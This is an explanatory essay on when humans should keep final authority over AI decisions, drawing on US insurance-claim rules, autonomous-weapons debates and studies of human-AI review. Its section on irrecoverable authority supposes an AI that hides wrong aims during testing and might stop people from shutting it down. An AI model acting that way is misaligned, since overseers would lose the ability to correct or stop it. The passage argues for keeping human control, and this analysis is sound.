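# Where Humans Should Keep Final Authority over AI Decisions: High-Stakes, Business and Political Settings

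## What does it mean to have final authority over an AI's decision?

Final authority over a decision is the power to make a choice that no one else in the process can overrule before it takes effect. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and legislators, courts and companies are working out which of these decisions a person must still be able to make or overturn. Health insurance in the United States is a good example because it involves everyday decisions, and many states have recently written detailed rules about them.

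A hypothetical patient has a damaged disc in her lower back, and her surgeon asks her insurer to agree to pay for an operation. American insurers call this step prior authorisation. An AI system compares the request and the patient's record with the insurer's criteria and recommends refusing the operation as not medically necessary. A physician who works for the insurer opens the file, sees the recommendation and must either sign the refusal or reject it. Insurers do use AI for this kind of work. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the American health-policy organisation KFF, cites a survey by insurance regulators of 93 companies in 16 states. Of the insurers that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning for a range of tasks, including prior authorisation.

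### Where a person can hold authority

Before the surgeon's request arrives, someone has decided what the system is for and what it may not do. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) regulates this stage by requiring health plans to put their review procedures in writing, tie their criteria to clinical principles and file the procedures with the state regulator. An AI tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely on group data alone. Whoever writes the criteria decides the broad outcome of many claims before patients make them.

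A reserved decision is one that a law or an organisation's rules forbid anyone to delegate to an AI system. California reserves decisions about medical necessity in health insurance claims. ArentFox Schiff's *California Claps Back on Insurer Use of AI* dates the law to September 2024, with effect from the following January. It says that an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. Other states reserve refusals in particular. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that Iowa lets an AI system carry out the initial review of a request but does not let its output be the sole basis for a denial. Stricter rules for refusals make sense, because a mistaken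 approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without treatment.

A supervisor can also watch the system work through many claims and step in when something looks wrong, for instance when refusals of back surgery double after a software update. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt an entire system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. The checklist also covers review after the fact, in which auditors sample a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, and examine both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Such an audit comes too late to help the patient with the damaged disc, but it may help later patients.

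She can appeal, however. KFF notes that the Affordable Care Act lets everyone with private coverage request an external review by a body independent of the insurer. The people who hear an appeal have final authority only if the refusal doesn't take effect until they decide. Otherwise, they can only correct it afterwards. California law delays some refusals. An insurer reviewing care that is already under way may not stop that care until the treating provider has agreed a new care plan, and letters to patients in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, must explain how to request continued benefits pending a hearing.

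Three common phrases describe people's role in such a process. With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when the insurer's physician has to sign. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person, such as the supervisor, watches and can stop it. With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts and no person can intervene in time, though people may have set the criteria and may still audit the results and hear appeals. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without individually evaluating medical necessity. The case may not have involved AI, and it ended in a settlement with a fund for the affected patients. Patients had a right to appeal, but on the department's account no person reviewed their claims before they were denied.

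The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" fit particular decisions better than whole systems. If software approves routine requests by itself but passes every likely refusal to a physician, people are out of the loop for approvals and in the loop for refusals. The phrases also don't measure how much of the work a machine does. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them. An insurer's system could read the file, weigh the criteria and draft the refusal letter without help, yet have no authority to send it.

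### Formal and effective authority

The physician who signs the refusal holds formal authority, the right to decide that a law, contract or set of rules confers. Effective authority is actual power over the outcome, and someone or something else may have it. Economists explained how the two come apart long before the current generation of AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal who can always overrule her subordinate's proposal but must spend effort to find out whether the proposal is any good. (Their name for effective authority is "real authority".)

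With probability *E* the principal becomes informed and picks the option she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate. He is informed with probability *e* and proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

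The second term covers the cases in which the principal accepts the subordinate's proposal. An uninformed principal does best to accept it, because she might well choose something worse on her own. So the subordinate, who has no formal right to decide any case, still decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of them.

If the insurer's physician is the principal, and she has time to study one file in ten while the system always produces a recommendation, then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the system's output settles nine claims in ten, although she signs every refusal. The model fits this case imperfectly because a human subordinate has a career and preferences of his own. For software, *α* has to stand for something else, perhaps how close its recommendations come to what a careful physician would have chosen. But the model does explain why a reviewer who rubber-stamps need not be lazy. When she has too many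 files, it may be the best policy available to her. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift effective authority to subordinates.

Control over what the physician sees also matters. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe that whoever controls the evidence and alternatives on offer can shape a decision without any right of final approval. Their subject is scientific research, but the point applies here too. If the physician's summary leaves out six months of failed physiotherapy, refusal looks like the obvious choice. If the screen offers "refuse" and "approve a cheaper injection" but no way to question the surgeon, the physician's choice narrows further. The people who designed the summary and the menu then share the effective authority, though the letter doesn't name them. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026)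 goes further and argues that AI agents move the main leverage in an organisation to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. He has not yet tested the framework behind this claim, but the claim is plausible for an insurer whose managers decide what the software should optimise.

The public dispute over insurers' use of AI is hard to resolve. ProPublica and other outlets have reported, according to KFF Health News, that insurers used algorithms to reject claims quickly, apparently with little review by a doctor. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". In principle, an insurer could truthfully say that a person makes every refusal even if its software effectively decides most of them. To find out whether the reviewers or the software effectively decide, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each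 file, what they looked at and how often they disagreed with the system.

### What makes an approval real

An approval is real if the person giving it has the time, information and competence to reach a different conclusion, and the power to act on it.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A physician with 400 files in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. The EDPS checklist proposes limiting the workload per shift and keeping reviewers free of other tasks while they review. California gives insurers five business days to decide on a request, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. These deadlines protect patients from delay but can leave reviewers less time for each file, so an insurer that wants both speed and proper review probably has to pay for more reviewers.

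Advice conflicts somewhat on what information the human reviewer needs. The EDPS checklist recommends plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning, along with confidence scores, which indicate how certain the system is of its output. Zheng and colleagues caution that explanations and scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. They say the reviewer must also be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. According to the National Law Review, Washington State's new law similarly requires the reviewer to consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which should lead the reviewer to consult the patient's record directly.

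The person with final authority must be competent to judge the specific case. A licence alone does not qualify a dermatologist to judge spinal surgery, and California's wording, "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", seems to reflect this. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that operators who feel less expert than the system tend to defer to it. This is one source of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

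People can lack the power to refuse in practice even when the rules grant it. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Sometimes the rules do not grant the power at all. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

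Lawmakers differ on how much independent judgement to require from human reviewers. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* compares two bills, both still pending in July 2026. Oklahoma's would require a qualified professional to review each determination but would let that person rely entirely on the AI output, so it would guarantee little more than a formal decision-maker. Pennsylvania's would require judgement independent of the AI recommendation for any adverse decision. Utah has already enacted a rule closer to Pennsylvania's. From January 2027, Utah will require independent medical judgement for refusals on clinical grounds.

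British data-protection law sets a similar test for automated decisions in general. According to a law firm's account on Chambers, a legal directory, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. But the ICO (2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

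### What counts as high stakes

A decision is high-stakes if getting it wrong could cause death, loss of liberty or other grave harm, especially harm that no one can undo. The stakes depend on how severe and how reversible the harm could be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented to the risk.

The back operation shows how much these can vary within a single line of business. If the insurer refuses to pay after the surgery, a successful appeal can cancel the patient's debt, but if it refuses beforehand and she loses the use of a nerve while she waits, no appeal will restore it. Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish between routine and reversible actions, which organisations may delegate broadly, and costly, risky or hard-to-reverse ones, which may need stronger authorisation.

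A new criterion that requires a longer trial of physiotherapy affects everyone with the same condition, while a single refusal affects one patient. The person who drafts the criterion may therefore be making a higher-stakes decision than any reviewer who later applies it. Yet almost all the state insurance laws that KFF surveys focus on the review of claims.

The patient consented to the risks of surgery when she agreed to the operation, but she may never have heard of the insurer's software, and her employer may have chosen the plan. The employer's choice of plan also affects her legal protection. Most American workers with employer coverage are in plans that their employer funds itself, and KFF expects federal law to override state AI rules for those plans. A state law that guarantees her neighbour a physician's decision may therefore not cover her.

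No formula combines these factors into a score, and reasonable people will differ on how to weigh a small harm to millions against a grave harm to one person. But the factors do show why a business or political decision can also be high-stakes. Refusing the operation is a business decision when a private insurer does it and a government decision when Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, does it, but the consequences for the patient's back are the same. The federal government is testing AI for some prior authorisation decisions in traditional Medicare in six states.

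Many business decisions carry low stakes. Trumpler and colleagues give the example of agents that replenish inventory within limits people have set, where a mistake usually means a surplus or a late delivery. Some public decisions have similarly low stakes, such as a council's choice of which day to mow a park. The stakes were higher with Ofqual's algorithm, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The students had not chosen this grading method.

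Suppose, finally, that the physician signs the refusal, the refusal is wrong, and the patient loses feeling in one foot. Accountability, moral responsibility and liability can then fall on different parties. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. California supports it by requiring the insurer to give the surgeon the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which depends on what a person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and under the California law the regulator can fine the health plan. There may be no one who can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

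Keeping the physician in place costs money and delays some treatment, and her judgement may be worse than the system's on some claims. Which properties of a decision justify keeping a person in charge of it?

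## Why should a person answer for high-stakes decisions?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a limited right to a human decision. They have the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The purpose of this right is less clear. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines possible justifications, from accuracy to dignity, and finds none that supports a general right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right "has failed on all counts".

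Both legal scholars discuss a right that an individual can invoke against a particular decision. A person can also answer for decisions by writing the rules a system applies, or by holding the power to stop it. Five common arguments for human responsibility support different combinations of these roles, and some of them fail once the machine decides better than people do.

### Reasons, and someone to stand by them

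When a decision takes away someone's liberty, income or medical treatment, they should be given reasons they can examine and dispute. Someone must answer questions about those reasons and stand to lose something if the reasons were bad. An AI system has no licence, job or seat in parliament to lose, so a person must be accountable for the decision.

Huq denies that states owe people reasons as often as this argument assumes. Police stop people in the street without explanation, the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without giving grounds, and legislatures pass statutes they never properly justify. He thinks a strict demand for reasons would choke the modern state. He also considers a narrower demand, that officials shouldn't make coercive decisions on a "mere hunch". He replies that automated decisions do rest on human reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose what the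 system should predict and which data it should learn from.

The point about unexplained decisions is not very persuasive, because unexplained street stops may be a fault in policing rather than a practice welfare offices should copy. The point about design is better, but if the reasons for a refusal lie in the design, whoever approved the design must still answer for them. A patient who wants to know why her insurer demands six months of physiotherapy rather than three will learn more from the person who wrote that requirement than from the physician who signed her letter.

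A signature can obscure who did the reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would analyse the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend a ruling. A referee would sign the ruling or revise it, and the state agency would investigate any discrepancy. The claimant would get written reasons signed by the referee, but she might struggle to defend reasons she had spent five minutes on. She would also know that only disagreeing with the software would lead to an investigation.

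In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right, modelled on due process (the legal guarantee of fair procedure), to contest AI decisions. Such a challenge would test whether anyone can defend the reasons for a decision, whether a person or an AI drafted them.

### Respect for the person judged

The dignity argument comes mostly from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It holds that whoever decides to take a person's life or liberty must understand what she stands to lose in order to respect her. A machine cannot understand this, so it wrongs her if it kills or imprisons her, even if a careful person would have made the same decision.

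Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that a machine lacks the "uniquely human capacity" to grasp what a person's life is worth because it is not alive. Christof Heyns, who brought the issue to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power of life and death over people (Stop Killer Robots, *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*). He applied the argument to policing as well as war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes his view that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity".

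Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, kept this separate from the question of whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, explain why the separation matters. The objection that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers no longer holds once they can. It also suggests that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as they harm no civilians. Rosert and Sauer prefer to base the case on the principle that only people may decide who lives or dies in battle, which better technology cannot satisfy.

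The premise about what respect requires is the weak point. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a soldier who kills out of hatred may fully understand that he is taking a life. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has published the complaint that both sides in this debate often caricature the weapons and misunderstand how they are used. Huq makes a similar reply about courts and welfare offices. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger air her flaws and rank her in a few minutes, and the stranger may simply dislike her, so she might keep more of her dignity in front of a machine.

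In *A Right to a Better Decision*, his Regulatory Review piece on Huq's article, Cary Coglianese adds that people who use eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers are apparently more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is some evidence that people do not always want a human to decide, though the stakes are much lower than in criminal sentencing. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that machines should decide because humans decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations" that this comparison leaves out.

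A German case suggests that having a human decide does not ensure respect either. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. A person would have given the order, but the court found that the provision treated people as objects. It objected to the state's grounds for killing, regardless of who made the decision.

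A related complaint about the grounds for decisions is that machines judge people by statistics about others. Huq sees some merit in this when the decision assigns blame. If a court punishes a man because nine in ten people like him are guilty, his own conduct makes no difference to the verdict, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to obey the law. But judges can also rely on statistics, and a machine can use evidence about the individual.

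Even opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about how strong the argument from dignity is. Sharkey (2018), who supports a ban, treats dignity as one reason among many. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, finds the case that such weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics sometimes claim, but strong enough to support a prohibition. The argument from dignity seems most plausible for killing and punishment, and least plausible for routine benefit claims, where most claimants probably want a correct answer soon.

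### The case the rules did not foresee

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her by mistake. According to the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, whose account Huq retells, the error was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

Taylor was the victim of a factual error, but her story is often used to argue more broadly that a person needs the power to override a rule or an automated system. Whoever writes a rule or trains a system works from past cases, and some future cases will differ from them in ways that matter. A person who meets such a case can see the difference and depart from the rule. Suppose the patient with the damaged disc could not do the required six months of physiotherapy because she was recovering from a broken hip. A sensible reviewer would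 see at once that the requirement makes no sense for her.

Huq answers that a reviewer who can make good exceptions can also make bad ones, and he cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions less accurate. He doubts that reviewing only the refusals people appeal would help. Wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal, some appellants will lie, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell an honest appellant like Catherine Taylor from a dishonest one. A benefit that goes to the wrong applicant may leave less for someone in need. If the system lacks an important fact, Huq would rather add it to the data for everyone than correct the outcome only for those who complain.

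This is good advice for broken hips, because the insurer can write the exception into its criteria. But someone has to notice the first case that needs it. Huq acknowledges that individual reviews might help diagnose faults in a system, and that seems to be their main value here.

Technology has also weakened the premise that only a person can spot the unusual case. Huq wrote in 2020, mainly about tools that predict an outcome from a set of chosen variables, whereas a language model can read the surgeon's letter about the hip. But we can't tell from the model's average accuracy whether it then responds sensibly. If one claim in 500 is unusual, a system that gets every unusual claim wrong and every other claim right is still 99.8% accurate. And Huq himself considers machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and decisions to make an exception often have one.

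### One fault, thousands of errors

Suppose an insurer handles claims from 10,000 patients, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly refused. If many reviewers work independently, they will wrongly refuse about 100 claims, and the number will rarely be far from that. If a single system decides every claim and has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it wrongly refuse them all, the expected number of errors is still 100. However, there is now a 99% chance that no patient is wrongly refused and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

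Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If each of *N* decisions has a probability *p* of error, and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total number of errors is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

For the insurer's 10,000 claims, the standard deviation of the total is about 10 when *ρ* is 0, about 100 when *ρ* is 0.01, and about 1,000 when *ρ* is 1. So a correlation too slight to notice in a pair of files makes the total ten times as variable. According to this argument, society should spread high-stakes decisions among people because a widely used system repeats its faults, while people's errors vary.

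However, people's errors are not independent either, because colleagues share training and prejudices. Variation between decision-makers is also a kind of injustice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. According to the studies Huq cites, differences between judges then almost doubled in some jurisdictions, and a defendant could get six more months in prison by drawing a harsh judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq points out that engineers can correct a biased system centrally, whereas nobody can correct hundreds of judges that way.

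They can correct it only if someone finds the fault, and that is hard for a reviewer who reads one file at a time. A supervisor with "stop-the-line" authority, who sees the totals, has a better chance. The insurer could also send a random sample of claims to physicians who do not see the system's recommendation, and compare the results.

### Authority that people cannot take back

Some decisions affect who will be able to decide later. If a health service lets an AI system allocate donor organs and dismisses the doctors who used to do it, ten years later there may be nobody competent to do the job. An AI system that controls weapons or a power grid might also be able to stop people from shutting it down. AI-safety researchers call a system corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down.

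An AI system with the wrong aims may behave well in every test and badly in a situation that the testers never tried. If people have given it control over irreversible decisions by then, they may be unable to regain control. They should therefore keep the power to withdraw any authority they give it.

This is a bet that one can write down. Let *q* be the probability that the system's aims are seriously wrong, *L* the loss if nobody can take its authority back, *l* the smaller loss if somebody can, and *c* the cost of keeping that possibility open. Keeping it open is worthwhile if

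*c* < *q*(*L* − *l*).

When *L* is enormous, even a small *q* justifies considerable expense. But nobody knows *q*, and a large enough *L* could seem to justify almost any precaution. The inequality also depends on the stop working. If the operators have forgotten how to run the grid by hand, *l* may be nearly as large as *L*.

Huq sees value in leaving room for second-guessing, because a conventional machine-learning tool needs fully specified goals and a legal system may want to revise its own. But he sees no reason why this requires a human decision in each case, since a political system can allow for correction elsewhere. He is writing about law, but the same reasoning applies to runaway machines. People can recover authority over a system that makes every individual decision, provided that a legislature, court or operator can really suspend it. Human rulers can also be hard to remove,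 which is one reason for elections and fixed terms, and the same caution should apply to whoever has the power to suspend the system.

### When the system makes fewer fatal mistakes

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city went back to human judgement under pressure from the community, and then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Some residents presumably had bad pipes for longer as a result.

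The people harmed by keeping a human decider are often not the people whose interests the decider is there to protect. Huq cites an estimate that machine-led decisions about the release of domestic-violence defendants could cut reoffending from 20% to 10%. Some researchers doubt that anyone can predict individual violence, but if the estimate is right, keeping a human judge gives the defendant a human hearing and puts the extra risk on people he might assault, who have no say.

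Whether the person at risk has agreed to the risk matters morally. A patient who prefers her surgeon's judgement to a more accurate system's is mostly risking her own health, and it seems reasonable to let her. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". But nobody can opt out on behalf of people harmed by a parole decision, or of civilians near a military target.

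Levesque (2024) uses the phrase "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated treatment, as when the well-off get premium human representation in legal disputes and everyone else gets cheap approximations of it. If human judgement is better for a certain kind of case, a right to it that depends on money or persistence will mainly benefit people who have them.

A more accurate system can still make more errors overall if it makes more decisions. If a new targeting system halved the share of strikes that are mistaken, but an army struck three times as often because it no longer had to wait for human approval, mistaken strikes would rise by half. Huq accepts that a human role might be worth keeping for this reason if it slowed the growth of lethal drone use without seriously harming a war effort.

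If the system still makes fewer fatal errors after all this, the argument from unforeseen cases mostly fails, as long as the testers included enough unusual cases. The argument about reasons still applies, because someone has to answer for the errors that remain. The argument about repeated errors applies too, because a system with an excellent average can still cause a rare disaster. So does the argument about irrecoverable authority, because a good record on familiar decisions cannot prove that the system has the right aims.

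The dignity argument also still holds, but its defenders have to say how many extra deaths they would accept for the sake of respect. If they would accept none, the choice depends on accuracy alone. If they would accept many, they have to explain to the families of the dead why a soldier's or defendant's claim to a human decider came first. A human decider is easier to defend when the extra risk is small or falls only on the person being judged.

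As an alternative, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, this right would require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's common performance standards. He wants further work on what due process, privacy and equality require of the system. Coglianese emphasizes making a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Under either approach, people would still have to choose the tests, set the acceptable error rate and withdraw systems that fail.

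### Responsibility without a person at the moment of action

Many proposals for autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", which means enough control for people to direct a system and be fairly held responsible for what it does. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives it a philosophical basis in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision-making process that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

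The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. One example of failure is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on snow in the background rather than on the animals themselves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

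The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. This understanding can come well before the action. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

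A hypothetical driverless bus shuttles between two airport terminals. It brakes reliably for objects but can't anticipate what pedestrians will do, so the airport runs it in a fenced lane. A suitcase falls into the lane, and the bus stops in time with nobody on board or watching. The bus meets the tracking condition because it did what its operators would want and would have driven on if the lane had been clear. The fence helps to meet the condition by preventing situations that the bus can't handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give separate lanes for automated vehicles as an example of this approach.

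The manager who put the bus into service knows that it can't cope with pedestrians and that she will have to answer for any injury. That satisfies the tracing condition. If she later removes part of the fence to save money and the bus hits a passenger, the responsibility traces back to her, even if she was asleep at the time.

Suppose instead that the engineers know about the weakness but assume that keeping pedestrians away is the manager's responsibility. The manager accepts that she is in charge, but nobody has trained her, and she believes the bus will stop for anyone. No one person both understands the bus and feels responsible for its use, so nobody meets the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap. Adding an attendant with a stop button would not close the gap if she had only half a second to press it, although she might well be blamed for an accident.

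Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar reasoning to programmers and military commanders. They doubt that commanders yet understand autonomous weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, so they share many of the critics' worries about current systems. But they reject the view that a human operator must initiate every attack.

Their account leaves two large questions open. The first is whose moral reasons a system should track when, for example, the passengers and the airport disagree. The second is whether an action under meaningful control is right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack may have full meaningful control, which is why she is guilty. A defender of the dignity argument could accept the whole account and still object that nobody considered the person whom the machine killed.

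### What each argument reserves for people

Under the argument about reasons, people must set the rules and defend them when challenged, but they don't have to make each decision. This fits Adams-Prassl's proposal to move human involvement "before, after, and above the loop".

Of the five arguments, only the dignity argument requires a person to make each individual decision no matter how well the machine performs. Someone can accept it for killing and imprisonment without accepting it for insurance claims. The argument from unforeseen cases also requires a person to make individual decisions, but only in unusual cases, and only while people handle those cases better than the system does.

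The argument about repeated errors is a reason for people to keep the power to stop a system, and that power should belong to someone who can see thousands of the system's decisions at once. The argument about irrecoverable authority is a reason for people to keep that power and also to decide who holds it. For example, a system may run the power grid, but it should have no say over who can switch the system off.

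## Do people who can overrule an AI catch its mistakes?

A person who can overrule an AI can correct its mistakes but can also replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. If a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors (30) but also reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions (38), the number of errors rises from 50 to 58.

If the same reviewer checks a worse system, one that gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 120 errors and wrongly overrules 32 correct decisions, so errors fall from 200 to 112. She is no more careful than before, but she has more errors to find and fewer correct decisions to overrule by mistake.

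### When review does more good than harm

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

which adds the errors she misses to the errors she introduces. Review reduces errors only if this total is less than *e*, which simplifies to

*e*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

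The two sides are equal when *e* is *f*/(*c* + *f*). For this reviewer that is 6.25%, so she does more harm than good if the AI errs less often. If its developer cuts the error rate to 1%, she helps only if she reverses fewer than about 0.6% of its correct decisions. A software update that makes the AI more accurate can therefore turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one, even if she works exactly as before.

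A physician who signs everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so she doesn't change the error rate. Telling her to be more suspicious will probably raise both numbers, which may or may not lower the error rate. She needs to get better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If *H* is the average harm from an error the reviewer corrects, and *h* the average harm from an error she adds, review reduces total harm only if

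*e*·*c*·*H* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*h*.

Suppose the 1,000 decisions are an insurer's refusals to pay for back surgery. With each correction, a patient gets an operation she needs, and with each new error, the insurer pays for one she doesn't. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as an unnecessary operation, the 30 corrections prevent 150 units of harm and the 38 new errors cause 38. That would justify having physicians check refusals even though they add more errors than they remove. But unnecessary surgery is dangerous too, so the ratio may be lower than five. Below about 1.3, review is no longer worthwhile. The insurer would also have to count the reviewer's salary and the delay.

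To apply either condition, someone has to find out which decisions were wrong. Radiologists can often find out from a biopsy or a later scan, but courts often can't, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have offended on release.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper compared these results using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI help did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

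The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Approving or refusing an AI's recommendation is a decision task, so the first result is the relevant one here.

Who was better at the task mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone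 and 90% with the AI. These figures imply that the people identifying birds corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (*c*), and that the people judging hotel reviews spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers (*f*).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If this is true, it is a problem for human review, because reviewers still need to be good at the task even after the AI becomes better at it than they are.

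Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears among the studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People using AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

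The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also found nearly all the papers and extracted nearly all the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a "sanity check". Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

The right comparison depends on the decision being made. If a law forbids leaving a decision to an AI, the relevant comparison is between people with the AI's help and people without it, and on average people decide better with it. A hospital that already has a good AI system and is considering adding a human reviewer should instead compare the AI and reviewer together with the AI alone. On average, the two together do worse.

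Some teams of people and AI do better than the AI alone. In an experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people guessed the answer to each question, saw the answers of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and the best AI on the team got about three quarters. Together they got 81.7%. These people were much weaker than the AI systems, so being the better party can't be the only way to know whom to trust. Disagreements between the two systems may have helped by showing people which answers to check. People seldom relied on their own knowledge against both systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers.

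### Doctors with an AI beside them

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4, worked through written cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls it the most rigorous test of its kind that he found. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

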